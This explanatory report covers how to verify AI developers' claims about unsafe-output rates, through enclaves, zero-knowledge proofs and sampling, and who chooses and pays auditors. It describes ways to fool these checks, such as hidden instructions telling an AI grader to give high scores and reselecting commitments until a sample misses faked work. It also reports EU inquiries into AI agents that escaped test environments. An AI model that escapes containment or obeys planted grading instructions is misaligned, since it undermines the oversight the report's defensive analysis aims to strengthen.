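Schnabl and colleagues' enclave run cost about 48 times as much as their GPU run, by the prices they report. They give the ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches their run on an ordinary processor without an enclave. At 500 tokens per output, grading the 300,000 outputs of the zero-defect test would cost about $8,700 and take one enclave machine two and a half years. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU, since the enclave only doubled the cost of running on an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves with GPUs to bring the total overhead down to about five times.

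The compressed model did about as badly outside the enclave, so the lower accuracy comes from the compression and a shorter context. Compression could also change the rate of unsafe outputs. The toxicity rates are similar, corresponding to 12 and 13 responses out of 500, but a test of that size couldn't show whether compression had doubled a rate of 1 per 100,000.

### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

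The pilot that Trask and colleagues published in November 2026 used a GPU enclave and a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Google supplied. AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, tested the model with part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, provided the tools the two sides used to exchange and approve code. In a second test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context.

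Evaluators want to hide their prompts because a model that has trained on them will score too well. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of training on leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. An evaluator that uses a developer's ordinary service has to send the developer readable prompts and trust a promise not to keep them.

In the pilot, Google streamed the model's weights into an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 GPU in its own cloud, and AVERI sent it encrypted prompts. AVERI's staff then decrypted the responses and graded them. The set-up was meant to hide the prompts from Google, and to hide the weights and the code that ran the model from AVERI.

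The paper puts the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia rather than from the pilot. The paper doesn't report what the pilot cost, how many prompts it used or any safety score, so the pilot is evidence that the method can work but doesn't show how safe Gemini is. According to the paper, the main obstacle is now the human work of drafting legal agreements and reviewing code.

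AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI couldn't inspect or restrict all of the code. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip maker are unlikely to conspire against a customer. That argument is weaker here, because Google owned the model under test, than if AVERI had rented the machine from one of Google's competitors.

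The pilot was still a large advance on OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which tested the obsolete model GPT-2 on five questions. Brundage and colleagues had called for pilots of more advanced auditing methods to help make their two highest assurance levels feasible. The pilot used one GPU, and the next technical hurdle is handling the largest models, which need many GPUs working together.

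### How a zero-knowledge proof works

With a zero-knowledge proof, nobody has to trust the chip. As Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) explain in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, the developer first commits to its model by publishing a hash of it. It then runs the model and uses special software to rewrite the whole computation as additions and multiplications of whole numbers:

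C(x, w) = y

Here C is the computation, x is the public prompt, w is the secret set of weights and y is the answer. The developer proves that it knows weights w that match the published hash and with which C produces y from x. Anyone can check the proof without learning w. For steps that are hard to write as additions and multiplications, the developer proves that each input and output appear together in a fixed table.

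Checking a result can take much less work than computing it. Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer claims that a weight matrix W times a matrix X equals Y, and each matrix has 1,000 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The checker can instead choose a random row of numbers r and compare (r·W)·X with r·Y, which takes about 3 million. If Y is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) points out that this check doesn't work for secret weights, because the checker needs to know W. Proof systems use more elaborate random checks on committed values, so the checker doesn't need to know W.

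### How long proofs take

Proofs for language models have become much faster. In March 2025, Polyhedra (2025), a company that makes proof software, reported about 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes one, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes the other. FlashProve's test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

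Two other papers, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (2026), help to show how the time grows with the size of the model.

| Parameters | Text covered | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 billion (GPT-2 Small) | 16 tokens | 104 seconds, 32 processor threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| About 0.8 billion (GPT-2 Large) | 16 tokens | 526 seconds, 32 processor threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
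| 7 billion | One run | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| 8 billion | 1 token | 150 seconds, one processor core | Polyhedra |
| 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 seconds for the parts covered | *zkLLMPoT* |
| 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds, one GPU | Solberg |
| 400 billion (17 billion active) | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds at 110 tokens per second, one GPU | Help Net Security |

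The systems were tested on hardware and amounts of text that differ too much for a fair ranking. Within one system, proving time can grow more slowly than model size. In *zkLLMPoT*, the proof for a model with 104 times as many parameters took only 8.3 times as long. Results for tiny models can be misleading because some software pads every computation to the same size. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, proving one type of component took about 6.3 seconds whether it was 64 or 768 numbers wide.

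Despite these times, the invented developer could use FlashProve to prove all of the month's traffic with about 35 H100 GPUs, assuming a model like Maverick and that each of its 10 million responses fitted with its prompt into 1,024 tokens. FlashProve takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software needs to process the same text, so a large provider that used 10,000 GPUs for that processing would need at least 700,000 to prove it all.

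FlashProve also can't handle more than 1,024 tokens at once, far too few for many real conversations, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes. Sable has handled 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds.

The proofs in both systems also cover a special version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary services round decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and with how the service groups requests. This can change a word, which can then change all the words after it. Sable's version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the ordinary version 86.3% of the time. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in a test of 192 stored replies from an ordinary service, none matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every token, even though nobody had swapped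 the model. A developer therefore couldn't prove last month's replies word for word unless it had already been serving the whole-number version. FlashProve offers a looser check that tolerates some differences, but this also makes cheating easier.

### Proving only a sample

A developer can avoid most of the computation by proving only a random sample of its replies. If a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as processing the text, proving 1 reply in 1,000 adds 7 to 9.5%. If the developer secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those replies, which the developer couldn't prove. The undercover queries in *IMMACULATE* are a version of this approach.

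Lim and Yong go further and prove only some of the steps in computing a reply. Their system divides the computation into chunks and commits to the values that pass from each chunk to the next. It then proves the first and last chunks, which handle the prompt and the answer, and a few random ones in between. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it proved 5 of 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds.

Such a small sample is weak evidence about any single reply. Three of the five chunks were chosen at random from the 161 in the middle, so a developer that faked one of those 161 would have a 3 in 161 chance of getting caught, or just under 2%. The auditor would need 160 separate audits of the same fault for a 95% chance of finding it. With 20 random chunks instead of three, each audit would have about a 12% chance of finding it.

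The developer also must not be able to choose the sample. If the software derived the selection from the developer's own commitment, a dishonest developer could keep making new commitments until the selection missed the fake chunk. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. Even if each sample had a 99% chance of catching the fake chunk, about 100 attempts would usually be enough, and they would take little more than a second. Selecting the sample with a random number from an outside source prevents this, as in the commit-then-sample protocol for logs.

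### A proof about the invented developer's logs

To support its claim of fewer than 100 severe defects a month, the developer could publish one commitment to the month's records and another to its grader, then prove the following:

g(r₁) + g(r₂) + … + g(r_N) < k

Here r₁ to r_N are the records, N is 10 million, and the grader g returns 1 for a defect and 0 for an acceptable response. Without revealing the records or the grader, the proof shows that the developer has N records and a grader that match the two commitments, and that this grader flags fewer than k of those records. An enclave could run the same calculation and sign the result.

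Setting k at 100 would fail an honest developer, because a grader that wrongly flagged 0.1% of acceptable responses would raise about 10,000 false alarms. The developer could prove that it had fewer than 10,200 flags, but that would be of little use to a buyer.

People would therefore have to read the flagged responses, which would take about 340 hours at two minutes each. An auditor with permission to read them could sign each verdict, and the final count could include only the flags the auditor confirmed. The other 99.9% of the month's conversations would stay unread. If customers didn't allow an auditor to read the flagged responses, the developer's own staff could review them, but the proof would then depend on the staff's judgement.

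The calculation wouldn't show whether the grader was accurate, because a grader that passed everything would produce a valid proof of zero defects. The auditor would still have to test the grader by planting known defects, but the commitment makes that test more reliable. The developer has to prove that the same grader judged the planted defects and the logs, so it can't use a strict grader for the test and a lenient one for the count.

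Bicakci also warns that a research proposal can contain hidden instructions telling the AI model to give it a high score. His system removes invisible text before grading and records what it removed. A customer's document could manipulate a grader in the same way, so an auditor could require the program that reads the logs to take the same precautions.

The proof would not show that the records were complete either, so the auditor would still need hidden test accounts to catch deletions. The records could also have come from a model other than the one the developer advertises. Scaramuzza and colleagues call a similar problem the "deployment integrity gap" and suggest closing it with remote attestation of the running service or a record of every response.

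People still have to judge the wording of the specification, because the proof will be correct for whatever definition of "severe" the grader's secret instructions contain. An auditor can compare those instructions with the published definition and then check that the commitment includes the instructions' hash.

FlashProve comes close to what this calculation needs. By default, it proves that a single token is the model's top choice after up to 1,024 tokens of text, which suits a grader that reads a short exchange and answers with one token for "defect" or "acceptable". The mismatch with ordinary arithmetic also matters less for a grader, because the developer can use the whole-number version from the start, and the auditor can test that version. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove the verdicts on a random sample of 300,000 responses in about 32 days. The proofs would fill 5.6 terabytes,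 and a computer with 24 processor threads could check them in about three days.

FlashProve hides a model's weights but not the logs, because whoever checks the proof needs the prompt and the reply. A suitable version would have to hide both, prove that they come from the committed records, and add up the verdicts. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe how to prove that each input belongs to a committed set, but the largest model they tested had 3.5 million parameters. Grading a hospital summary would also require a limit higher than 1,024 tokens, because the grader has to read the patient's record.

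### How these protections can fail

Everyone who relies on an enclave has to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the manufacturer's secret keys leaked, whoever had them could sign an attestation for a program that never ran. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that readers can rely on whichever one they trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also increases the risk to the logs, because a flaw in any one of the chips could expose them.

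Physical attacks are a more immediate concern. In 2025, researchers published several ways to defeat enclaves if the attacker has physical access to the machine, including one that gives the processor false information about where its data sits in memory. In ordinary cloud computing, the operator has little to gain from attacking its customers. In an audit, a developer that hosts the enclave has physical access and possibly a reason to falsify the result, while an auditor that hosts it could try to steal the logs. The best solution is probably to host the enclave in a data centre that neither party controls. Both parties can also reject chips whose built-in software is older than an agreed version, which helps with flaws that updates can fix.

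Answers can also leak information. If an auditor may ask whether there were fewer than k defects for any k it chooses, seven questions are enough to find the exact number between 0 and 127. If it learns that there were 90 defects across all customers and 87 without a certain hospital, it can work out that the hospital had three. The parties can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance and having the enclave shut down after answering them. An auditor's program could also hide part of a patient's record in a score with many decimal places, but a yes-or-no answer leaves little room for this.

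Repeated proofs can reveal a model's weights too. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a secret model would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so he recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public. The fast method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds instead of zkLLM's 388 seconds, but it reveals a few of the weights to the checker each time. FlashProve hides the weights for about 16 million requests, after which the developer needs another 39 minutes to make a new commitment. Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could still reveal something about the weights. This version doesn't address that risk, but releasing proofs on a fixed schedule would help.

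Even if nobody can break an enclave, whoever hosts it can shut it down at any time, as Trask and colleagues note. A developer that hosted its own audits could start ten, stop those going badly and publish the best. In the Cambridge design, each enclave publishes an attestation before anyone loads a model, so an abandoned audit would leave an attestation without a result. The auditor and developer could agree beforehand to count any such audit as a failure.

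## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even with secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs, people have to test the grader and review what it flags. When the evidence is confidential, readers depend on the auditor's willingness to report bad news.

Suppose buyers think a developer's claim is as likely to be true as false. If a careful auditor approves 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, its approval should make buyers 95% confident. If the auditor is afraid of losing clients and approves half of the false claims it catches, it approves 52.5% of all false claims, and its approval should make buyers only 64% confident. Checking more outputs would hardly help, because even a perfect test would raise that figure to just 67% if the auditor still approved half of the false claims it caught. If the evidence were public, a competitor or journalist could repeat the work and expose the auditor.

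### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to make auditors more truthful comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had had to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their pollution in three seasons each year and reported to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

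Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. They randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a reformed system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
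3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also repeated readings at plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeat readings exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

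The reforms cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining. But auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of particle readings as just under the limit, while 14% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a survey about six months after the last audits. The reductions were mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of its responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power, against under 10% for readings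 less than 1.5 times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

The researchers tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each reform contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But every auditor in the reformed system became eligible for it at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

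### What would carry over to AI developers

Gujarat had 42 participating audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, whereas AI has a handful of developers and not many more qualified auditors. Random assignment could still work even with only three auditors. A developer could easily guess which one it might get, but none of them would gain future work by pleasing it. Assignments should probably last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for work in which an auditor needs time to learn a client's systems.

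Repeat checks should work even better for AI than for pollution, because a second auditor can grade exactly the same outputs as the first, whereas a factory's emissions can change between visits. If the grader wrongly flags only 0.1% of safe outputs, a second person could review everything flagged in a sample of 300,000 outputs in about ten hours. However, a repeat check exposes the confidential records to another organisation.

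It would be better for developers or regulators to base an auditor's accuracy bonus on how many planted defects the auditor finds, with a deduction for false alarms, than on how often the auditor's results match repeat checks. Severe defects are so rare that an auditor who approved everything would almost always match those checks and collect the bonus.

The experiment also relied on powers that nobody yet holds over most AI developers. Plants in Gujarat risked closure if they failed to submit an audit, yet about 30% of those in the study submitted none in a given year. An AI developer that volunteers for an audit could withdraw after being assigned a strict auditor. Even an accurate report might not lead a developer to reduce its defects unless customers or regulators acted on it, as Gujarat's regulator did against the dirtiest plants.

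### Reputation, rotation and penalties

An auditor that wants to stay in business has some reason to protect its reputation, particularly in a small market where auditors are well known. Credit-rating agencies had the same reason before the 2008 financial crisis. But as AI policy researcher Keller Scholl explains in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, banks paid them to rate packages of loans, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

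The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client, according to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. A fixed audit fee therefore isn't enough to make an auditor independent if the auditor also sells the client other services.

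Penalties for bad audits are often too small to deter them. Scholl reports that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. If an auditor would lose a client worth $1 million a year by exposing its false rate, it could stay silent, pay such a fine and still make money. Andersen's failure did it far more harm, because its clients left. But governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few, and a regulator with only three AI auditors would be even more reluctant to close one. It could instead make an auditor that fails repay several years' fees.

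The evidence for rotating auditors is also weak. Gujarat's old rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Neither rule prevented widespread false reporting. One likely reason is that each plant chose its next auditor, so auditors known for leniency still got work. Rotation might work better if someone else chose the replacement. In the United States, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of company auditors, but the 2002 reforms left it out.

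### Who pays AI evaluators in 2026

CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the AI industry hasn't settled who should pay evaluators. METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, accepts no payment from AI companies. Its funding comes mainly from donations, including from foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR used to be open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits that Elizabeth Barnes of METR described in a forum post. It now refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers.

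METR still depends on AI developers for access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that developers give METR large amounts of free model use, and that METR has acknowledged this gives it a reason to keep relations "cordial". Of the 15 evaluation reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR produced 12 in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. An auditor of private customer records, by contrast, could not work without the developer's cooperation.

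Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four outside assessors, charges the companies it evaluates. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the organization generally asks for a fair market price, refuses payment that depends on the result, and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company from the evaluation. These rules remove the most obvious temptations, but a developer could still decline to hire Apollo again after a critical report.

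Accenture's position is closer to Andersen's. Anthropic pays the consulting firm directly for its embedded evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The group promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but a damaging report could still hurt sales it has a stake in. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer.

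Donors can create conflicts of interest too. AVERI's backers include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, complains that many evaluators share board members, advisers and donors. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser at Transluce. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, notes that much of the money comes from effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many people worry that AI could cause human extinction, and that critics have attacked some evaluators for these ties.

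A donor's fear of AI might lead an evaluator to exaggerate defects, but personal ties to AI company employees might lead it to excuse them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. The two biases can't be relied on to cancel out, but planting both defective and acceptable outputs in an auditor's work would reveal either one.

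Developers also choose their own assessors, though not necessarily lenient ones. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls OpenAI's four partners credible but criticises the terms of the partnerships. A developer that chooses its assessor can also dictate the assessor's working conditions. SecureBio agreed to five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four, though at least 20 are often necessary according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. In four eight-hour days, one person could read 960 outputs at two minutes each. Finding no defects would support a claim of fewer than about 1 defect in 320 outputs, which is far too weak to verify a rate of 1 in 100,000.

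### Auditors who work for rivals

Evaluators are already short of time and computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they and other testers often share a single rate-limited connection to a model. Barring evaluators from working for competing developers would make good auditors even scarcer.

Suppose four developers each need an auditor, and each auditing organisation can audit two at a time. Two organisations are enough if they can work for rivals. If each can work for only one developer at a time, the developers need four organisations. If the organisations must also change clients every three years and wait two years before working for a rival, the developers need at least seven.

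Such a bar also makes an auditor more dependent on a client that pays it. An auditor with four clients that pay equally would lose a quarter of its income if it upset one and lost the contract, while an auditor with only one client would lose all of it.

A better solution may be to restrict individuals rather than whole organisations. METR keeps its embedded team at Anthropic separate from its other staff. It also has new employees practise protecting secrets under mock questioning, keeps a log of slips and near misses, and warns staff that betting on public prediction markets could reveal inside knowledge (METR, 2026). These precautions reduce accidental leaks but can't stop someone from memorising a secret and taking it to a new job.

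Developers can also limit what an auditor could leak. Clubic reports that Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. An audit of a defect rate doesn't require such details, so a developer has less reason to demand exclusivity for an audit than for a study of its research. The grader's instructions and the customer list are still worth protecting, but barring only the few people who see them from working for other developers would remove far fewer auditors from the market than exclusivity would.

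### Proposals for changing who chooses and pays

Under one proposal, governments would set a safety standard, such as a maximum defect rate, and license private organisations to verify that developers meet it. Scholl attributes versions of this proposal to Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, and to Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Developers that volunteered for certification would gain some protection from lawsuits. Supporters hope that competition between the organisations would produce better ways of measuring safety.

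Scholl objects that because developers would choose and pay the licensed verifiers, the verifiers would compete on speed and low cost while doing the minimum the government required. Government approval didn't stop rating agencies from inflating ratings. Some developers might even prefer a lenient verifier because they wouldn't bear the full cost of an accident. A verifier with several clients could leak one developer's secrets to another, though the threat of losing its licence would discourage that. Limiting it to one client would protect secrets better but make it even more reluctant to fail that client.

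Koivula and Tlaie would instead have AI companies pay into a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and estimated in 2025 that this contribution would be $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. That is more than enough to check a defect rate, since paying people $100 an hour to read all 300,000 outputs in the zero-defect test would cost about $1 million.

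The fund's assessors would need to see confidential records, but its own staff wouldn't. Because Koivula and Tlaie want to rotate assessors, each could eventually learn the secrets of several rivals. A bar on working for competitors would leave the fund fewer assessors to choose from but wouldn't make them financially dependent on one developer. Keeping the fund independent of its contributors is harder. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to provide the first money, and a company unhappy with a report could threaten to stop contributing. A legal duty to contribute would help. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show whether a fund could withstand such threats, because the plants didn't pay into the pool.

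Government evaluators wouldn't need fees from developers. Christina Knight, discussing the creation of the US AI Safety Institute with Lawfare, said that companies and academics do good safety research but that more was needed on the general models underlying AI products. Government staff could still leak secrets by leaving for a rival developer. A long ban on such moves would make hiring harder, and METR already finds hiring difficult because AI companies pay high salaries. Governments are also open to political pressure. Scholl doubts that any arrangement can insulate safety findings from politics, and points out that solid evidence of vaccines' safety hasn't kept them out of politics.

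A regulator could also assign private auditors at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Scholl objects that this removes the reward for being a better auditor. But the regulator could give more pay or more work to auditors that find more planted defects, so they would compete on accuracy instead of on pleasing developers. The leak risk is the same as with a common fund, and the shortage of auditors is a more immediate problem. If there are four qualified auditors and a bar on working for rivals excludes two, the regulator can only draw from the remaining two, and a developer that can reject one of them is choosing its own auditor.

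Large customers could appoint and pay an auditor themselves without waiting for a regulator. A group of hospitals, for example, could jointly hire one to check the software that drafts their patient summaries, and make the vendor's cooperation a condition of the contract. The auditor could work from the hospitals' own records and would need little from the vendor beyond its definition of a severe error. Hospitals outside the group could use the published result without paying, so the members would need to agree on how to split the bill before the audit began.

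## What regulators and courts can compel and keep confidential

A hospital can require an audit before it buys software, but the vendor can turn down the sale. Regulators and courts can demand records without a developer's consent and punish false answers. So far, the new AI laws have dealt mostly with catastrophic risks and runaway agents rather than everyday defects. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require developers to measure or publish a defect rate. Older laws against misleading advertising offer a more direct way to check a rate that a developer reports.

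### Demands under the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's powers escalate, starting with requests for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can request the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep and any additional information it needs to assess their compliance.

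A defect rate could count as additional information. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. If the Commission suspected that a developer was hiding injuries caused by its chatbot's advice, it could reasonably ask how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice and what records support the answer. But the developer has no standing duty to calculate that rate. Incident reports can't replace it, because they don't include the total number of outputs. Ten injuries in a month would be a rate 1,000 times higher if the chatbot gave 10 million responses that month than if it gave 10 billion.

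If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, the AI Office can run its own tests on the model. *Article 92* mentions access through the model's programming interface and access to its source code. The more detailed *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* adds the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can therefore demand roughly the access that Altman promised to outside evaluators. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would track the Commission's tests, which helps keep the test prompts secret.

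To check a reported rate of unsafe outputs in customer traffic, the Commission would need records as well as the model. It would have to request a random sample of responses under Article 91 and handle them in line with privacy law. Article 91 doesn't specify how many customers' conversations the Commission could demand, so a developer might well challenge such a request in court.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. METR and Apollo would have to explain their agreements with OpenAI, but the rule doesn't automatically exclude them. A developer can object to an expert who isn't independent or qualified, but it can't choose the expert itself.

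### What the Commission must keep secret

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets and source code, to request only the data they strictly need, and to delete it once they no longer need it. Experts must also maintain security measures, and the Commission can dismiss any who don't.

Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, it can require a developer to justify each claim that a document contains a business secret, supply a redacted version, and briefly describe each redaction. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. Even a genuine secret can be disclosed if there is an overriding interest in disclosing it, though the developer first gets at least a week to object. These rules are stricter than the terms of METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

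These rules mainly govern what the parties to a case can see. Articles 91 and 92 do not require the Commission to publish what it learns, so it could verify a rate without buyers learning what the rate is.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies if it refuses access to its model. The Commission normally has five years to impose the fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends before the EU's Court of Justice.

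The fine under this part of Article 101 is for misleading the Commission, so it wouldn't apply if a developer advertised a false rate to customers but gave the Commission the true one.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that a Commission spokesman said the recipients were in the US, Europe and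 Asia.

In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It therefore asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

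Any power to demand information is limited, since a company can't hand over a count it never made. The threat of a fine for an incomplete answer may encourage the company to make the count, though it could argue that it answered with everything it knew.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The dispute matters less for a defect rate based on customer traffic, because customers use models that are already on the market.

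In December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Bloomberg, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU in an open letter to go further. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and called for the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results.

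### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety framework and a report with each new model. The largest developers' reports must assess catastrophic risks and say whether outside evaluators took part, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). These developers must also report to the state, normally every three months, on the risks from their internal use of models. The state's emergency services office receives only summaries of these risk assessments and keeps them confidential, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

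Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. They must also keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

*California SB 53* (2025) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gave 1,000 people the wrong dose in separate conversations would fall outside this definition, so the ban would not cover a false claim that it had done so only ten times. The legislature also exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

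New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's SB 53. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted this difference when both were still bills. New York also lets developers redact trade secrets from their published safety plans. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act would let a regulator count incidents but not calculate their rate, because it would not provide the total number of outputs.

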